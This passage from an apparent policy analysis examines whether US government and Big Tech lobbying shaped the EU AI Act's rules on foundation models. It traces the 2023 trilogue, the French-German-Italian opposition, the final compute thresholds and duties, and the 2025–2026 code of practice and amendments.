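Axios asked Tudorache about pressure from technology companies. He answered that Parliament had consulted everyone for nine months and that Big Tech had "tried to muscle in". He said he had heard "all possible arguments" and that Europe still could not leave foundation models and generative AI unregulated, "whether the big companies like it or not". Axios also asked about Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's view that the EU had moved too fast. Tudorache thought it had moved "just in time". He called the White House's voluntary commitments a good start but not enough, and compared them with the EU's code of conduct on misinformation, which had taught him that voluntary compliance achieved nothing.

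These remarks answer people who would rather rely on promises from companies, but they do not address the State Department's specific points about undefined terms, small firms or the difference between building a model and using it. Tudorache had argued for covering the models before the American analysis, and even before ChatGPT appeared. After its release, he said that the chatbot had exposed a "blind spot" in EU policy, as the Deccan Herald reported. In April 2023 the negotiators in Parliament promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) called on them in August to keep that promise.

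Tudorache also predicted that American rules would end up not very different from European ones, though perhaps organised sector by sector. Three years later, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, similarly told Axios (2026) that the two sides often deal with the same concerns, although US safeguards tend to come through court cases.

Some European governments were more receptive than Tudorache. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that member states had echoed some of the American concerns in their response to Parliament's text. The same person had described the US comments as cooperative, and may not have been a neutral judge of how they were received. But Bloomberg itself also reported that some countries feared over-regulation would make Europe less competitive, and France, Germany and Italy soon took that position in the trilogue.

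## Did US pressure change the outcome of the trilogue?

When the trilogue opened in June 2023, negotiators had to reconcile two plans. The Council's 2022 position applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission, while Parliament's Article 28b placed duties directly on foundation models. By October, negotiators were considering a compromise that sorted models into tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that every provider would have had to show how it followed EU copyright law. For a top tier of "very capable" models, negotiators were also discussing independent audits and a duty to reduce risks.

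The plan became public on 17 October. Microsoft had already taken a similar position in a paper dated 13 October, asking governments to cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the company had inside knowledge of the talks. That seems a fair inference, although Parliament's text had also treated some models more strictly than others. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, comparing it to regulating the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car.

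### The November breakdown

On 7 November 2023, Spain, which held the Council Presidency, proposed that the Commission alone should enforce the rules on foundation models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Commission could have demanded access to a model and punished violations. For "high-impact" models, it would have used internal or external red teams, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses.

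Two days later, France, Germany and Italy told a Council working party that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models (Wang, 2025, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*). Parliament's negotiators walked away from the talks. In a joint paper of 19 November, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and the use of model cards, which are short documents that describe a model. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) objected that a code with no outside check and no penalties could hardly be mandatory.

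France, Germany and Italy could not block the law alone, because a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have almost half of that population, so they needed only one ally. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) described a Council majority for binding rules as unlikely, and reported that Parliament rejected the three countries' alternative. Both sides had a reason to settle, because the whole Act could have failed if they had not agreed before the European elections of June 2024.

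On 28 November the Spanish Presidency sent the member states a compromise that it said contained "only very limited obligations". The compromise had two tiers. Providers of all general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document them, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The three countries' codes of practice remained, but as a way for companies in either tier to show that they were meeting these legal duties, and the codes had to be approved.

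### What the negotiators agreed

The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023 and ended in a deal late on 8 December, though europeansources.info dates the deal to 9 December. According to the same source, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

The final law is stricter than the November draft in some respects. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the final threshold as 10^25, a tenth of that. Wang notes that GPT-4 was still the only model at the time to exceed it. But a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computing power, unless the Commission uses its authority to change it.

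The negotiators also added a requirement that providers of systemic-risk models do adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. They extended the risk-assessment duty to include risks from a model's "development", as Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) shows. The November draft mentioned only risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service and using it.

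In other respects the negotiators made the law more lenient. Providers of ordinary models no longer had to evaluate them. The negotiators also dropped the November draft's proposal to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. They exempted open-source models from the documentation duties, except for models that pose systemic risk.

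The table compares the known American requests with the final law. The comparison is rougher for 2023 than for 2022 because the 2023 requests come from press accounts.

| US request | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the provider's responsibilities from those of downstream companies (2022) | The company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the high-risk duties. Under Article 53 model providers must still document their models, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and summarise their training content. | Partly met |
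| Avoid compliance costs that favour large companies (2023) | Articles 51 and 55 reserve the extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations. Small providers still have the Article 53 duties. | Partly met |
| Regulate how people use models, not how companies develop them (2023) | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whatever a customer does with the model, and Article 55 covers risks from development. | Refused |
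| Accept experts who are only "sufficiently" independent (2023) | Article 55 requires no outside experts, so companies may test their own models. The Commission may appoint independent experts for its own evaluations. | Met |
| Protect trade secrets and compensate companies for disclosure (2022) | Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, and the duty to inform downstream companies respects them. There is no compensation. | Partly met |

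The State Department had warned about the burden on smaller firms (second row). The tiers addressed this by leaving the heaviest duties on the largest developers, most of which were American.

### Who wanted each change?

Others also wanted several of the changes that the US government sought. The rule on independent experts most closely matches the US position, but BSA also opposed outside assessment, according to Wang. The final article doesn't mention such experts, which is closer to Microsoft's request to delete them than to the US edit. The Spanish Presidency had accepted internal red teams a month before the deal.

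Microsoft and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, supported limiting the risk duties to the largest models, as did some supporters of regulation. In the last days of the talks, Stanford CRFM proposed two tiers, with disclosure for all commercial providers and stricter duties, including outside audits, for models with a large effect on society. Its researchers judged that the basic disclosures would cost little beyond what most developers already did, and asked companies that complained about costs to name the expensive items. No known document shows the US government asking for tiers.

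The decision not to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems as such matches what Washington asked for in 2022, and Google, Microsoft and BSA had asked for the same. A simpler explanation is that applying these requirements was the Council's idea, Parliament had preferred separate duties for models, and by December the negotiators had built the chapter around models.

Large companies did not get everything they wanted. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. The negotiators kept the requirement to publish a summary and widened it from copyrighted material to training content in general.

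### What the meeting counts can show

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the weaker rules mainly to large American companies. Its best-known evidence is a count of meetings, based on data that Parltrack, a database of Parliament's activities, collected from members' public records on 12 October 2023. The group counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the visitors by type.

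It found 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. Senior Commission officials held another 97 meetings, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce met members of Parliament most often.

These figures are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence about the trilogue. Members of Parliament held 225 of the 277 meetings before their June vote, and then adopted Article 28b. The industry totals combine American and European companies, and the counts leave out national governments, the source of the November opposition. The group also had a category for governments and public bodies, but gave no figure for meetings with American officials.

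Whether the lobbying before June failed is debatable. In March, when lobbying was busiest, Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. By June they had replaced this with Article 28b, which Corporate Europe Observatory counts as a success for the companies. Wang treats the same article as proof that Parliament resisted them. Both readings are defensible, since the article was milder than the March proposal but set out the duties itself, while the Council's text left them for the Commission to specify later.

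### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Wang's study is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University. It traces the shift in the second half of 2023 largely to European "small and medium-sized enterprises", by which it mostly means the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Wang reconstructs the order of events and then tests three explanations for why these companies succeeded where larger American ones had not:

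- They had privileged access to their own governments. Wang finds good support for this. Aleph Alpha had at least twelve meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023, one of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August. Mistral's leaders dined with President Emmanuel Macron.
- They used different arguments or tactics. Wang rejects this, because both groups talked about European competitiveness and both warned of dire consequences.
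- Officials found them more credible. Wang thinks this likely, since the two companies stood for Europe's hope of technological independence, but concedes that the evidence is indirect.

Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to Mistral, had been France's minister for the digital economy. He wrote that the foundation-model rules would in effect prohibit European large language models.

The thesis's main inference rests on timing. American companies lobbied hard before June without success, the two European developers joined in afterwards, and the rules became milder. But June was also when Parliament had to start bargaining with the Council, and a compromise would probably have been milder than Parliament's opening position regardless of who lobbied. Wang also overstates how mild the final law was, writing that it merely encourages self-regulation for most general-purpose models, when Article 53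 binds their providers. Wang compares kinds of company and does not test the effect of pressure from the US government, and acknowledges that some of the documents needed to establish causes were unavailable.

The label "small and medium-sized enterprises" is also misleading. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a broad range of smaller technology firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. This makes sense if most of its members build on other companies' models, as the firm in Lyon does. The two developers were not purely European interests, either. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had invested in Mistral and that Aleph Alpha had partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia.

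Even so, influence through national governments explains the November breakdown better than the alternatives. France, Germany and Italy openly caused it, and the French and German governments had been listening to companies with a direct stake in the result. These governments also had their own reasons to want a European AI industry. A Commission briefing that Wang cites put the American share of foundation models at 73 per cent and the Chinese share at 15.

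### Is there a trail to Washington?

No document or named witness has come to light that links the US government to a change in the law. Such evidence could be a note or email in which a member state cites the American comments as a reason for its position, a negotiator's on-the-record statement to that effect, or a phrase in the law that first appeared in the American edits.

The last test is mostly impossible to apply because the State Department's line edits are not public. The only edit whose exact wording is known, "sufficiently" independent, is not in Article 55. In its note of 28 November, the Spanish Presidency credited the positions of Parliament and the Council and recent feedback from "delegations", meaning the member states. The note has no reference to Washington, but this proves little, because a government could have passed on American arguments in that feedback, as Bloomberg's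 unnamed source suggested some had done. Still, the same governments had heard similar arguments from companies at home, and it is hard to identify anything they did in November that they wouldn't have done without the State Department.

The clearest American parallel is with a duty on developers rather than an exemption. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. The order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the European drafts of November. The Europeans may have borrowed it, although Microsoft had also suggested a computing threshold in its paper of 13 October, according to Wang.

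The order also weakened the State Department's argument. Less than four weeks after Bloomberg reported that the department wanted Europe to regulate the uses of AI and not its development, the White House imposed a duty based on how much computing power went into training a model. The duty was narrower than those in Article 28b, so American officials could still consistently call Parliament's text excessive, but they could no longer easily argue that a government should not regulate the models themselves.

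### Pressure after the law passed

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Companies need not sign the code, but until a European standard is available, providers of systemic-risk models can rely on it to demonstrate compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter arguing against adopting the code in its current form. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that the letter also went to several European governments. A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving it. As in 2022, the US had approached both the EU and national governments. Former negotiators of the Act, meanwhile, warned the Commission against weakening the law. The letter did not stop the Commission from publishing the code in July 2025, but it may have affected the wording,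 which was not yet final when the letter arrived.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU amended the Act that summer but barely changed these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves Articles 51, 53 and 55 unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only a paragraph on codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Elsewhere, the amendments widen the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, over systems that a company or its corporate group builds on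 its own model.

The larger changes concern high-risk systems, for which the EU postponed the main duties in areas such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. In the earlier example, the American company already answers to the Commission for its model, while the firm in Lyon has another year before most of the duties for its hiring tool apply.

The amendments also strengthen the firm's right to information. The supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. If a company turns another provider's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a conversion. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. In 2022 the US asked the Council to delete an earlier version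 of these duties if it forced companies to disclose confidential information.
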